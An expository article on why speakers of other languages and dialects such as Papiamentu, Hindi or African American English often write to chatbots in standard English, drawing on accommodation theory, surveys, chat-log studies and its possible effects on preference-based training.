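# Switching to standard English with chatbots: speakers of low-resource languages and dialects

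## What counts as switching to standard English for a chatbot?

Many people who speak another language or a dialect in daily life write to chatbots in standard English, the variety that schools teach and that readers expect in formal writing. A university student in Curaçao, a Caribbean island with four everyday languages, might speak Papiamentu, the local creole, with her family, use Dutch at university and type to a chatbot in English. She is a composite based on survey results in *Beyond Bilingual* (Bush, Minnaar and colleagues, 2026). Of 42 students surveyed at universities in Curaçao and Aruba, 73.8% named Papiamentu (spelled Papiamento in Aruba) for family, 59.5% named Dutch for university and 66.7% named English for AI.

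Her choice has consequences outside her own conversation because companies train later models on chat records and on people's judgements of chatbot answers. Researchers also run cross-cultural alignment evaluations, which test whether a model's answers fit the values, norms or knowledge of different populations. If many users choose as she does, their languages will appear less in chat records than in their daily lives. Whether this also biases training is a separate and harder question.

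Switching means using standard English with a chatbot in a situation where the speaker would use another language or dialect with a person. Staying means using one's own language or dialect with the chatbot. Both definitions rely on several older terms, some of which researchers use loosely.

### Languages, dialects and registers

Linguists draw no sharp line between a language and a dialect. *Natural Language Processing for Dialects of a Language* (2024), a survey of language technology, applies "dialect" to regional, national and social varieties and describes the boundary as a matter of nuance. A dialect has its own regular grammar, vocabulary and sounds. In African American English, for example, a grammatical rule distinguishes "she be working", which means that she works habitually, from "she working", which means that she is working now.

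Standard English is also a variety of English. *Standard English* (Trudgill, 1999) describes standardisation as determination, codification and stabilisation, which roughly means that a society selects a variety, records it in grammars and dictionaries, and its forms settle. Standard English is not an accent, and Trudgill estimates that perhaps 9 to 12% of people in Britain speak it with a regional one. It also has national versions, such as American, British and Indian. Its prestige comes from schools, publishers and employers. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (Ugwuanyi, 2026) follows the linguist Rosina Lippi-Green in discussing the belief that it is inherently better than other varieties as the "myth of the standard language".

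Register is the style of speaking or writing that fits a situation, such as a casual or formal style. It varies independently of dialect. For example, "Can't make it, stuck at work" is casual standard English, and a preacher can give a solemn sermon in a nonstandard dialect.

Switching to standard English is different from code-switching, which means alternating between languages or varieties within one exchange. The Curaçao student who writes to a chatbot only in English has switched but hasn't code-switched. A classmate who moves between English and Papiamentu from one message to the next has code-switched, and has stayed in Papiamentu for part of the conversation.

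A low-resource language has little digital text or labelled data to train models on, however many people speak it. Labelled data is text that people have marked up for a task, for instance by tagging each review as positive or negative. Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, contrast Javanese, which has more than 69 million speakers but a minimal presence on the platforms that supply text to language models, with Icelandic, which has about 320,000 speakers and a disproportionately large presence. Bengali has far more speakers than either, but *Structural Silence* (2026) reports that a leading collection of Indian-language text has about 30 billion tokens of Bengali (tokens are the word pieces that models process), while a large English collection has about 2 trillion tokens, roughly 67 times as many.

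A language can also have plenty of text but little annotation. Persian appeared on 0.9% of the websites whose language the web-survey firm W3Techs could identify in July 2026, ahead of Arabic at 0.6%. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) therefore describes Persian as short of annotation rather than text.

Researchers do not all use "low-resource" this way. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) reviewed 150 papers and found no agreed definition. Data was the most common criterion, but some papers counted speakers, experts or software tools, and Quechua was labelled low-resource despite its millions of speakers. *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!* (2021) argues that the term has become nearly meaningless because researchers have applied it to Japanese, Dutch and Finnish. That criticism is fair, and it is a reason to define the term by data. *Contextualising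 Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) adds that a language can stop being low-resource, and gives Arabic as an example.

### Four shifts that look alike

An English message to a chatbot may be the end point of quite different changes.

| Shift | To a person | To a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Another language to English | Mi gusta hot dog i pastechi di keshi mas tantu | My favourites are hot dogs and pastechi with cheese |
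| Dialect to standard | My landlord be coming in without knocking. Can he do that? | My landlord keeps coming in without knocking. Can he do that? |
| Casual to formal register | paris next month. flights hotels? | Good afternoon! I'm planning a vacation to Paris in the coming month ... |
| Mixed language to plain English | What is the reason for doing a 워밍업 세트 before the main 운동? | What is the reason for doing warm-up sets before the main exercise? |

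None of these pairs shows a real person switching. A student in the study by Bush and colleagues wrote the Papiamentu sentence to the chatbot, and so stayed in Papiamentu; the English is a translation. The landlord messages are invented. The travel messages are machine-written rewrites from *Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025). The Korean-English question comes from *OLA* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to turn ordinary prompts into mixed-language sentences.

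The first two shifts are switching in the ordinary sense. A change of register alone is not, because a speaker can make it without leaving standard English. Users may even write less formally to chatbots than to people. Zhang and Yu had a language model rate users' messages on a five-point scale and found that those to human agents were 14.5% more polite and formal, and 5.3% more fluent in grammar, than those to chatbots. They do not show that the same people wrote both sets, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the two groups of users. Still, the finding is a reason to measure "more standard" and "more formal" separately. Somebody could drop her dialect and her "please" in the same message, and on a single scale the two changes would partly cancel out.

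The fourth shift counts as switching to standard English when the speaker would have mixed languages with a person. People do mix languages with chatbots. Oh and colleagues examined 335 Korean-English conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs.

Hindi written in Latin letters is still Hindi. "कल मेरा इंटरव्यू है, क्या पहनूँ?" and "Kal mera interview hai, kya pehnu?" are the same question about what to wear to an interview tomorrow, and they differ only in script. Writing "I have an interview tomorrow, what should I wear?" instead of either one is a switch if the writer would have asked a person in Hindi. Latin letters are the normal choice for much casual Hindi online. *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* (2025) cites a 2014 study of mixed Hindi-English social media in which 93.17% of native Hindi speakers' posts were in Latin script and 2.93% in Devanagari, the script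 of printed Hindi. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) describes the same habit in casual Hindi-English mixing. Treating Latin letters as a sign of English would therefore miscount many Hindi messages as switches.

Language-detection software makes related mistakes. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 ChatGPT conversations from volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Their language detector is prone to mislabeling mixed text and Hindi and Urdu written in Latin letters. For India, Nigeria and Pakistan, they kept only the labels "English" and "not English".

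### Why English text does not show a switch

Even a perfect detector would not solve the main problem, which is that the same message can be a switch for one person and not for another. Suppose three people each type "Can you check my essay?" The first grew up speaking only English. The second is a student in Lagos who speaks Yoruba at home but would write to a lecturer in English. The third is the student from Curaçao. Only the third has clearly switched.

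The language a person uses with a chatbot has to be compared with what they would have used with a human in the same situation, and that can depend on which human. The Curaçao student would ask a lecturer in Dutch and a friend in Papiamentu, so using English with a chatbot is a switch either way. The student in Lagos would use English with a lecturer and perhaps Yoruba with a friend, so whether she has switched depends on which of them the chatbot is standing in for. Chat logs can't settle this, so a researcher has to choose the human counterpart and state the choice.

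Knowing where users live is of limited help in identifying who has switched to English. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found 65 languages among 37,845 WildChat conversations from Australia, with English at 60.7% and Persian next at 11.3%. An English chat from Sydney may come from a Persian speaker or from someone who speaks only English.

National statistics have a subtler problem, selection bias, which arises when the people studied differ systematically from those left out. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) studied 54,841 users of Microsoft's Copilot chatbot and compared the share in each country who wrote mainly in English with the estimated share of the population who know English. In Africa, Asia and Oceania, the first share tended to be higher. People generally need some English to write in it, so if the estimates are right,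 knowing English must have been more common among Copilot's users than in the population as a whole. Some of these users may well have switched to English too, but the comparison can't show how many, and Daepp and Slaughter call their study descriptive.

The same doubt applies to *Whose Facts Count?* (2026), which found English in 76.3% of 600 chats sampled from a public collection, although English speakers make up only an estimated 25.9% of internet users. It is unclear how much of this gap comes from people switching to English and how much from English speakers being over-represented in the collection.

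Following the same users over time removes some of this uncertainty and shows how much the situation matters. In the Nigerian conversations that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella grouped as casual greetings, English accounted for 50.6% when users were mainly expressing themselves and 90.2% when they were asking for information or requesting a task. Comparing a chatbot conversation about homework with a talk among friends would therefore confuse a change of purpose with a change of listener. The volunteers also reported only their age and gender, so we can't tell from their chat histories what they speak at home.

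Better evidence requires linking the chat logs to outside information, such as a survey. Bush and colleagues matched each student's answers about language habits to that student's chats, so they could tell when the person writing in English was a Papiamentu speaker. This evidence is still imperfect. Conversations with family, at university and with AI differ in topic as well as in listener. The chatbot also opened every conversation in English, which could have prompted students to use English through accommodation (adjusting one's speech towards or away from a partner's).

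An experiment could go further and observe switching directly instead of inferring it from averages. Researchers would give the same people comparable tasks with a human partner and with a chatbot, in random order, and vary the language in which each partner opens the conversation. A difference in a person's language between the two conversations would count as a switch.

### From chats to a trained assistant

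Suppose the student asks a chatbot, in English, what to bring to her aunt's birthday, and it gives two answers. Answer A suggests a bottle of wine and a card. Answer B suggests finding out what the others are cooking and bringing a tray of pastechi, the filled pastries of the islands. She may pick the one she likes better, or a company may pay somebody else, perhaps in another country, to choose. In either case the company can store the question, both answers and the choice. A large collection of these records is called preference data. Ugwuanyi argues that companies typically tell paid raters to reward correctness, accuracy and consistency, and that this favours standard English. His argument is about language ideology, and he does not measure the effect on any model.

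People cannot judge every answer a model might give, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would choose. It takes a question and an answer and returns a score. If a rater chose answer A over answer B to the same question, training adjusts the reward model so that A scores higher than B. After training on many thousands of these pairs, it can score answers that nobody has rated. If raters tend to prefer a certain tone or a certain kind of English, answers with those features will tend to score higher, whatever the raters' reasons.

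In the last step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant answers many questions and the reward model scores the answers. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The resulting assistant may suggest wine to the next person who asks about a birthday, even though no rater saw that person's question. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the assistant directly on the chosen and rejected answers, a method called direct preference optimisation. With this method, Oh and colleagues taught models to reply in the language that users of mixed Korean and English expect. Training on about a thousand examples substantially reduced errors in the choice of language, including for language pairs not in the training set.

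## What does research on accommodation predict?

The student from Curaçao wrote her birthday question in English, although she would have asked a friend in Papiamentu. Psychologists and linguists have studied such choices in conversations between people for half a century. Their theories suggest several reasons for her choice, which lead to different predictions about which language she will use next time.

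### Convergence, divergence and their motives

The psychologist Howard Giles and others have developed communication accommodation theory since the early 1970s. Its central idea is that people adjust how they talk to reduce, keep or increase their social distance from a partner. In *Communication Accommodation Theory*, Giles and Ogay (2007) distinguish convergence, or sounding more like the partner, from divergence, or accentuating the differences. They use the term maintenance for when a speaker keeps her own style whatever the partner does. Adjustments range from speaking faster to switching languages.

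Speakers converge "upward" when they shift towards a more prestigious variety, as when a job applicant copies the speech of an upper-class interviewer. Giles and Ogay describe a widespread norm of converging towards people who speak the standard or prestige variety. But people don't always favour the prestigious variety. Many Swiss Germans would rather risk speaking French to French-speaking compatriots than have them reply in standard German, which is prestigious but which many Swiss Germans don't identify with.

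Using standard English with a chatbot looks like upward convergence, but the theory allows for more than one motive. People converge partly to be understood, because a shared style makes communication more effective and the partner easier to predict. They also converge to win approval, since people tend to like those who resemble them. *Communication, context, and consequence* (Giles, Coupland and Coupland, 1991) cites experiments in which speakers with a stronger need for approval moved closer to their partner's loudness and pauses. People also converge more toward those with power over them. In role-playing exercises at a bilingual workplace in Quebec, foremen converged more to the language of managers than to that of workers.

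Giles and colleagues concede that practical goals sometimes explain convergence better than a wish for approval does. For example, local people in Thailand's tourist trade often become proficient in their visitors' languages, while many tourists learn little or no Thai.

People who want to mark their identity can instead speak less like the person they are talking to. In a 1977 experiment in a language laboratory, a very English-sounding speaker surveyed Welsh people who were learning Welsh. He asked his questions in English, including why they were learning "a dying language with a dismal future". They answered that question in broader Welsh accents than they had used for a neutral one. Some added Welsh words, and one woman said nothing for a while before gently conjugating a rude verb into the microphone.

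A later pair of experiments in Belgium suggests that such a reaction can take strong provocation. When a French-speaking Belgian demeaned the Flemish while speaking English, only about half of the Flemish students who heard him switched to their own language. They did so only when the investigator had stressed both sides' group membership and the students had known from the outset that the man was hostile to Flemish aims. When he asked the threatening question in French, nearly all of them switched.

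These motives would produce different behaviour with a chatbot. A user who wants to be understood should write in whichever language she thinks the chatbot handles best, and return to Papiamentu once she sees that it handles Papiamentu well. A user who wants approval should match the chatbot's language, and match it more closely the more status she grants the chatbot. A user who wants to mark her identity should stay in her own language, especially when English feels imposed.

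A speaker's beliefs about a chatbot may influence her choice of language more than its abilities do. Giles and colleagues describe studies in which people shifted towards the way they believed their partner spoke, regardless of how the partner actually spoke. Some pairs who sounded alike at the start ended up further apart, because the lower-status speaker was aiming for the fast, standard speech that people associate with high status, while the higher-status speaker was aiming for slower, less standard speech. A Papiamentu speaker who thinks of chatbots as English speakers could likewise switch to English believing that she is matching the chatbot, even if it writes good Papiamentu.

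### The imagined listener and the expected language

A conversation with a chatbot often begins with an empty text box, so the user has no speech to converge towards. *Language style as audience design* (Bell, 1984) is relevant here because it explains a person's shifts in style mainly as responses to an audience, and applies the same reasoning to a bilingual's choice of language. The person addressed has the most influence, followed by other participants in the conversation and then by overhearers, whom the speaker knows to be within earshot. Eavesdroppers have none, because the speaker doesn't know they are there.

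Bell's best evidence comes from people who deal with the public. Using another linguist's recordings of a travel agency assistant, he calculated how far she moved from her usual pronunciation towards her clients'. To win business, she went on average about 55% of the way with clients from the three occupational classes below her own. With clients from the two classes above her, her shifts were slight and inconsistent.

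Bell argues that when encounters are too short for staff to fine-tune their style to each client, they settle on a house style that suits an "ideal client". A chatbot user similarly has to write for an imagined listener. If she imagines one who speaks English, audience design predicts that she will write in English.

Audience design also makes two less obvious predictions. If the student knows that company staff may read her chats, they are overhearers, and she should shift slightly towards their language. If the thought hasn't occurred to her, they are eavesdroppers and should have no effect. A clear privacy notice could therefore, in principle, lead users to write slightly more English. The second prediction is that long-time users should drift back towards their own varieties, if familiarity with a machine has the same effect as familiarity with a person. In interviews in a Northern Irish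 village, people spoke less standard English to an English visitor in the second hour than in the first.

The linguist Carol Myers-Scotton's markedness model centres on the situation rather than the listener. According to *A Theoretical Introduction to the Markedness Model* (1999), members of a community associate each kind of situation with one expected language or variety, called the unmarked choice. Any other choice is marked, and speakers can use it to renegotiate their relationship. For example, almost everyone in Luxembourg speaks Luxembourgish as a first language and French fluently, yet *The Social Meaning of Bilingual Talk* notes that alternating between the two in one conversation would be marked.

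Bush and colleagues derive two opposite predictions about chatbots from this model. If no language is yet expected when talking to a machine, people's choices should vary with the topic and with the language the chatbot uses. If English-language software has already made English the expected language, people should mostly use it whatever the topic. Their results don't clearly support either prediction. English dominated both of each student's conversations, but the chatbot had opened in English, and language choice clearly varied with the topic for only one of the two chatbots.

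The theories' predictions differ most when a chatbot opens in Papiamentu. If the student uses English to suit her listener, she should answer in Papiamentu. If English is the unmarked choice for machines, the greeting may strike her as odd and she may answer in English anyway. Both influences seem to operate in conversations between people. In *Accommodation of Conversational Code-Choice*, Bawa, Choudhury and Bali (2018) found that bilingual speakers adapt to each other's choice of language, that the adaptation lasts for several turns, and that its strength depends on how marked the language is in that context.

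### What people do with machines

The best-known experiments on adapting to computers concern single words. In *The role of beliefs in lexical alignment*, Branigan, Pickering and colleagues (2011) had participants take turns with a partner naming pictures and picking out the picture the other had named. They told some participants that the partner was a person and others that it was a computer, although the partner's responses were always scripted. They measured how often participants reused the partner's word for an object, for example calling a bench a "seat" after the partner had.

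Participants tended to reuse their partner's words, and did so more when they believed the partner was a computer than when they believed it was a person. The tendency was even stronger when they thought the computer was basic rather than advanced. Pickering, Branigan and colleagues (2010) reviewed research of this kind in *Linguistic alignment between people and computers* and concluded that alignment with computers is stronger than alignment between people and aimed more at successful communication.

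*Let's Talk about Dialogue* (2016), however, reports that in spoken tasks people matched a computer's words and sentence structures no more than they matched a person's. They also matched a robotic voice no more than a more human-like one, even though listeners had rated the robotic voice as less competent. Priming could explain this result, because a word people have just heard comes to mind more easily, whoever said it. Because priming depends on earlier wording, it can help explain why a student answers an English greeting in English, but it is a much weaker explanation for why she types English into an empty chat box.

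The evidence on the choice of language itself comes from games. Parekh, Ahn and colleagues (2020) collected 439 conversations between a chatbot and bilingual speakers of Hindi and English for *Understanding Linguistic Accommodation in Code-Switched Human-Machine Dialogues*. The person and the chatbot each had a list of friends and had to ask questions to find the friend they shared. People mixed Hindi and English significantly more when the chatbot mixed them than when it kept to one language.

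For *Strategies of code-switching in human–machine dialogs*, Geckt, Fricke and Wintner (2025) recruited 389 people in the United States who described themselves as fluent in Spanish, most of whom considered it their second or weaker language. The participants played 1,556 games with a bot that ran on GPT-4. In each game, one player described a route on a map and the other tried to reproduce it. The researchers gave no hint that mixing languages was welcome, whereas an earlier Spanish–English version of the game was titled "Charlemos en Spanglish!" ("Let's chat in Spanglish!").

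The first experiment had 218 people in five groups, and the bot followed a different rule for choosing its language in each. With the unmodified bot, which used whatever language GPT-4 produced, participants changed language in 6.0% of their messages. When the bot always replied in the language the participant had not just used, they did so in 32.9%. Surprisingly, this didn't spoil the game. Geckt and colleagues suggest that participants may have taken the bot's behaviour as a courtesy, with each side trying the other's language. But participants disliked a bot that changed language at random, rating their enjoyment at 70.0 out of 100, compared with 83.6 for the unmodified bot.

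In the second experiment, the bot used Spanish, and 65% of participants' messages were in Spanish, compared with 31% in the first. The two experiments had different participants and rules, so accommodation may not explain the whole gap, but the theory predicts a gap in this direction. If a bot can draw Spanish from people who are mostly stronger in English just by using it, people who are stronger in another language may likewise switch to English with a bot that uses English.

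People also seem to mix languages less with a bot that mixes them clumsily than with one that mixes them naturally. Bilinguals often put a masculine Spanish article before an English noun, as in "el spoon", even though the Spanish word for spoon is feminine. They very rarely put a feminine article before a noun whose Spanish equivalent is masculine, as in "la fork". Participants produced 17 mixed phrases of this general kind with an all-Spanish bot, 110 with a bot that wrote phrases like "el spoon", and 58 with a bot that wrote phrases like "la fork". They also enjoyed the game less with the "la fork" bot than with the all-Spanish bot (74.7 against 86.0). The phrase counts pool everybody's messages, so a few participants may account for much of the difference.

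Geckt and colleagues told participants that they would be working with "a partner", so it is unclear whether participants thought the partner was a machine. The study is therefore better evidence about how people respond to a partner's language than about how they treat chatbots in particular.

Bawa, Khadpe and colleagues (2020), in *Do Multilingual Users Prefer Chat-bots that Code-Mix?*, compared a chatbot that always mixed languages with one that only nudged users towards mixing. They describe nudging as a "low-risk low-gain" policy that all users found equally acceptable. Users who rated the mixing bot higher also tended to mix languages in return. This resembles the link between liking and similarity in accommodation theory, but the correlation doesn't establish whether liking led to mixing or the other way round.

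In *Can code-switching improve the user experience with a dialogue system app*, Brixey and Traum (2026) tested a spoken system for recording Choctaw, an Indigenous American language. First-language Choctaw speakers were more receptive to a version that alternated between Choctaw and English than to an English-only one. People who use English with a machine may therefore do so even though they would prefer another option.

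The most direct evidence on why people avoid a language comes from *Toward a Multilingual Conversational Agent* (2023) by Choi, Lee and Lee. According to Bush and colleagues, its participants saw conversational agents as monolingual and avoided languages they thought the agent would fail in. They also changed how they spoke after an exchange went wrong, as some speakers of African American English do with voice assistants. These practical reasons fit the motive of being understood, but the study dates from a time when agents were much weaker. If the expectation of failure keeps people using English, it should fade as they use better models, though perhaps more slowly than the models improve.

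### What chatbots do in return

People accommodate to each other in conversation, so the chatbot's choice of language matters too. Kim, Li Chen and Sotnikova (2026), in *Query-Following vs Context-Anchoring*, tested what happens when a user changes language mid-conversation. They translated 182 English conversations into German, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic, then changed the language of only the user's last message. The newest of the five models they tested date from late 2025, and developers have since released stronger ones.

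| Model | Replies in the new language after a change from English | Replies in English after a change to English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.6% | 95.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.3% | 73.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.3% | 51.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.1% | 7.7% |
| Command R+ | 89.3% | 0.8% |

When a user switched from English to another language, all five models usually switched too. When the user switched to English, GPT-5 nearly always followed, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Command R+ nearly always kept using the earlier language. Instructing the models to answer in the language of the latest message made almost no difference. Claude Opus 4.5 followed the user into English 7.7% of the time without the instruction and 7.1% with it. The models' accuracy on the tasks varied much less than their choice of language, so Kim and colleagues treat the difference in language choice as a matter of policy rather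 than ability.

This pattern gives little support to the idea that chatbots pull people into English once a conversation has started. With two of these models, a user who began in Spanish would have had trouble getting an English answer at all. For these languages, the cause is more likely to lie in the user's first message.

Kim and colleagues tested only well-resourced languages, so their findings may not hold for low-resource ones. Bush and colleagues instructed the chatbot to reply in the language of each message, but when one student wrote in Papiamentu, it answered in Spanish. The student replied, in English, "Speak Papiamentu!" Such mismatches preceded only a small share of the language changes in that study, but they show how a conversation can fail to stay in the user's language even when the user is willing to keep using it.

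A chatbot that follows the user's language can also reinforce the user's assumptions about it. Giles and colleagues discuss experiments in which men believed they were talking over an intercom to an attractive woman. The women sounded lively and outgoing, as the stereotype predicts, and the men's own manner may have contributed. Similarly, a user who assumes that a chatbot is an English speaker could write to it in English, get English back and never learn how well it would have handled Papiamentu. This is an inference from the theory and from the models' behaviour, since neither study followed users' beliefs over time.

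### Which motives apply to a machine?

Communication accommodation theory grew out of encounters between people who could like, respect, hire or snub each other. A chatbot has no social standing, so people have little reason to want its approval. Giles and colleagues say the wish for approval is stronger when a partner has high status or the speaker may meet them again. These conditions apply only weakly to a chatbot, if at all. People may still carry over habits from human conversation, and they may want the approval of a teacher or colleague who will read the result.

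Wanting to be understood is the motive that applies most easily to machines, because it does not depend on social standing. It fits people's greater tendency to copy a "basic" computer and the reasons that Choi, Lee and Lee reported. The evidence is still indirect, because Branigan and colleagues measured word choice within one language, and the participants in the 2023 study were describing their own behaviour.

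Expectations about the situation could also influence language choice when there is no approval to gain. A student who has always used computers in English may write to a chatbot in English because they expect to use English with computers. An observer could mistake this for a wish to be understood. The two motives predict different behaviour if the chatbot first shows that it handles Papiamentu well, as the table sets out.

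| Reason for using English | The chatbot first shows that it handles Papiamentu well | The chatbot opens in Papiamentu | A reader who values English will see the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| To be understood by the chatbot | English falls sharply | English falls, if the greeting suggests competence | Little change |
| To win the chatbot's approval | Little change | English falls | Little change |
| To win a reader's approval | Little change | Little change | English rises |
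| English is the expected language for machines | English persists at first | English persists or falls slowly | Little change |

No study described here has tested these predictions side by side. The easiest experiment would change only the chatbot's opening language, but it would separate the motives poorly, because priming, approval and understanding all predict a move towards Papiamentu. Varying whether the chatbot demonstrates competence in Papiamentu would be a better test. Even then, a student might keep using English because she expects better answers in it, so researchers would need to ask what she expected of the answers as well as whether she expected the chatbot to understand her.

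Identity needs a different test because it predicts that people will keep their own language rather than switch to English. Researchers could adapt the Welsh experiment by having a chatbot belittle Papiamentu in English partway through a conversation. The insult would give users who only wanted to be understood no reason to change language, so any who switched to Papiamentu would be asserting their identity to the chatbot.

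## How often do speakers of other languages use English with chatbots?

Surveys and chat logs both suggest that switching to English is common among speakers of some languages and much rarer among speakers of others. In surveys, researchers can ask people which languages they use with chatbots and with other people. Chat logs record only the language used with the chatbot, but they cover far more people.

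### What people report

Some of the clearest figures come from *REALITYTEST* (2026), a survey by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute on how people try to find out whether they are talking to a human or a machine. The final sample had 784 people from 49 countries, who took part in English, Spanish, French, Hindi or Mandarin. The researchers also asked for each person's primary language and the language they mainly use with AI.

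| Language of the survey | Participants | It is their primary language | They mainly use it with AI | Primary speakers who mainly use another language with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 151 | 130 (86%) | 20 (13%) | at least 110 of 130 (85%) |
| Mandarin | 142 | 70 (49%) | 42 (30%) | at least 28 of 70 (40%) |
| Spanish | 152 | 129 (85%) | 98 (64%) | at least 31 of 129 (24%) |
| French | 142 | 91 (64%) | 71 (50%) | at least 20 of 91 (22%) |

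The last column follows from the two before it. Even if all 20 people who mainly used AI in Hindi were primary speakers of Hindi, the other 110 primary speakers must have mainly used another language. Most of the Hindi speakers said they mainly used English. The pattern was similar among the 197 people who took the survey in English. Of these, 150 called English their primary language, but 189 mainly used it with AI, so at least 39 of the 47 people with another primary language mainly used English with AI.

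These figures probably overstate how often Hindi speakers in general use English with AI. The researchers recruited through Prolific, an English-language website where people take surveys for pay. Hindi speakers who know no English, and so could not switch to it, are unlikely to be on Prolific. The Hindi group was also young, with a median age of 26, and 91% of its members used AI every day.

Most of the Hindi group (84%) lived in India, but the Mandarin group's most common countries of residence were Canada (30%) and the UK (25%). Many of those Mandarin speakers presumably use English with people as well, so the Mandarin row is a poor guide to what users in China do. In every row, some people who use English with AI have not switched, because they, like the student in Lagos, would also have used English with a person in the same situation.

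Asking for one main language also misses people who use two. In the Italian survey behind *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), respondents could name more than one. Almost all chatbot users (95%) used Italian and 52% used English, so about half must have used both. English was more common among graduates (56.5%) than among other users (38.2%). In explaining their choices, many respondents wrote that they preferred English for work and Italian for personal matters. Twenty-six used Italian almost exclusively because they did not know other languages well enough, and they felt this limited what they could do with chatbots.

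The results from Italian speakers, whose language chatbots handle well, suggest that people often switch to English for only some of their messages. A Hindi speaker who said in the *REALITYTEST* study that she mainly uses English may also write some of her messages in Hindi.

### What students in Curaçao and Aruba did

Bush and colleagues come closer to measuring switching because they asked the same students which language they mainly use with several kinds of listener, then watched them use a chatbot. Of the 42 students, 35 named Papiamentu or Papiamento as their main language with friends, and 28 named English as their main language with AI, so at least 21 students, half the sample, gave both answers. English was not the leading language with family, with friends or at university. In Curaçao's 2023 census, English was the main home language for 3.8% of people, compared with 78.8% for Papiamentu.

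The students' behaviour was more mixed than their answers. Each of them had two five-minute conversations with a chatbot, the first about their studies and career plans and the second about local food and traditions. Before collecting data, Bush and colleagues registered their predictions that students would use mostly Dutch and English in the first conversation, and more Papiamentu, Papiamento and Spanish in the second. The table gives the average share of a student's messages that were in Papiamentu, Papiamento or Spanish.

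| Students | University conversation | Culture conversation |
|---|---|---|
| All 42 | 14.9% | 23.6% |
| 18 who used GPT-5.5 | 2.8% | 22.4% |
| 24 who used Llama 4 Maverick | 23.9% | 24.5% |

Across all 42 students, the share rose from about 15% to 24%, as predicted, but the increase was not statistically significant. If the topic made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time, and researchers usually require less than 5%. The combined share of Dutch and English fell from 78.1% to 67.4%, but this change also narrowly missed the threshold after Bush and colleagues corrected for testing two outcomes.

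These percentages are unstable because the conversations were short. Students averaged five to seven messages per conversation, so a single message in Papiamentu could move one student's percentage by 15 or 20 points.

Only the students who used GPT-5.5 showed a significant shift, but the design can't establish that GPT-5.5 encouraged them to use their own languages when the topic was local, because Bush and colleagues did not assign the models at random. Each student got whichever model was available at that data-collection session, and the students may have differed between sessions. The two groups already differed widely in the first conversation, in which the Llama students used Papiamentu, Papiamento or Spanish for 23.9% of their messages and the GPT students for 2.8%. That gap may be due to the models or to the students' backgrounds.

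The chatbot's English greeting is a more serious problem for measuring how often people choose English. Bush and colleagues began every conversation with the same greeting to keep the conversations comparable. They told students that the chatbot did not know their preferred language and that they could answer in any language. Even so, the students probably adapted to the greeting and wrote more English than they would have in an empty chat box. The greeting can't explain the survey answers in the same way, because those concerned the students' use of AI in general. But the students completed the survey after both conversations, which may have made English come to mind more readily.

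The order of the conversations is another confound, because the university conversation always came first. By the time students discussed food, they had used the chatbot for five minutes and might have felt freer to try their own languages whatever the topic. Swapping the order for half the students would have separated the effects of topic and order.

In a comparison group of 20 international students at a medical school in Curaçao that teaches in English, the share of messages in English fell from 99.0% in the first conversation to 87.1% in the second, when some students switched to Urdu, Punjabi, Spanish or other languages. The drop was statistically significant and suggests that the pattern is not limited to the islands' own languages. However, the same doubt applies here, because all 20 students also had the conversations in the same order.

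Dropout may also have affected the results, since 22 of the 64 people who began the main study left before the end. If some of them left because the chatbot handled Papiamentu badly, the remaining sample contains too many students who were content to use English.

In an exploratory analysis of the 35 students with complete answers, those who rated themselves more familiar with AI changed language less often during the conversations. Each extra point on the five-point familiarity scale was associated with about 1.3 fewer changes. Bush and colleagues suggest that frequent users may have learned that English yields better results. The analysis can't confirm this, because it counted changes of language, and a student who wrote only in Papiamentu would also have made none.

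### What chat logs add

Daepp and Slaughter studied 686,722 conversations that people in 227 countries and territories had with Microsoft's Copilot between April and September 2024, a much wider view of the world than a few hundred survey participants can provide. They sampled up to 250 users from each country and kept only those with at least five conversations, to exclude people who had just tried the chatbot out.

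In Asia, Oceania and Africa, the share of users who wrote mainly in English tended to be higher than the estimated share of the population who know it. In Europe and the Americas, it was generally lower. Early chatbot users are probably at least as likely to know English as the rest of the population, so many Europeans and Latin Americans must have written mainly in another language even though they knew English.

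The estimates of how many people know English are rough. Where their two data sources disagreed, Daepp and Slaughter used the higher figure, which makes an excess of English harder to find. This makes the results for Asia, Oceania and Africa somewhat more credible, although both estimates for a country could be too low.

Daepp and Slaughter also compared how often people used each language with how well language models perform in it. They measured performance by averaging 15 models' scores on MMLU-ProX, a test of knowledge and reasoning available in 29 languages. People used nearly all the languages that scored below about 65 less than a hundredth as often as English, including Arabic, which has hundreds of millions of speakers. Above 65, use generally rose with the score. African languages were almost absent from the conversations, and the five in the test averaged 41.3, compared with 58.1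 for the languages of Asia and Oceania and 64.6 for those of Europe and the Americas.

This pattern could arise because people avoid languages that chatbots handle badly, but the study is descriptive, and other causes could also produce it. Languages with low scores tend to have little text online and many speakers in poorer countries, where fewer people use chatbots. Schooling is another possible explanation. In two-thirds of the countries, most users used Copilot mainly for schoolwork, and this use was more common in poorer countries. Pupils whose schools teach in English would have asked a teacher the same questions in English.

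The sampling also makes some languages look rarer than they are. The sample includes at most 250 users per country, so a language spoken mainly in one country could account for no more than about 0.5% of the 54,841 users, even if everyone sampled there wrote in it. Such a language would look very rare next to English, which people use in dozens of countries, unless Daepp and Slaughter reweighted the counts, and they do not mention doing so. Spanish, French and Arabic have speakers in many countries and are not limited in this way, so the sampling is less likely to explain why Arabic is rare.

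The figures also reflect the models of 2024. Daepp and Slaughter note that models have since improved, particularly in languages other than English. The threshold of 65 therefore describes one chatbot's users in one half-year. A language that fell below it then may be well above it now, though its speakers may not have changed their habits.

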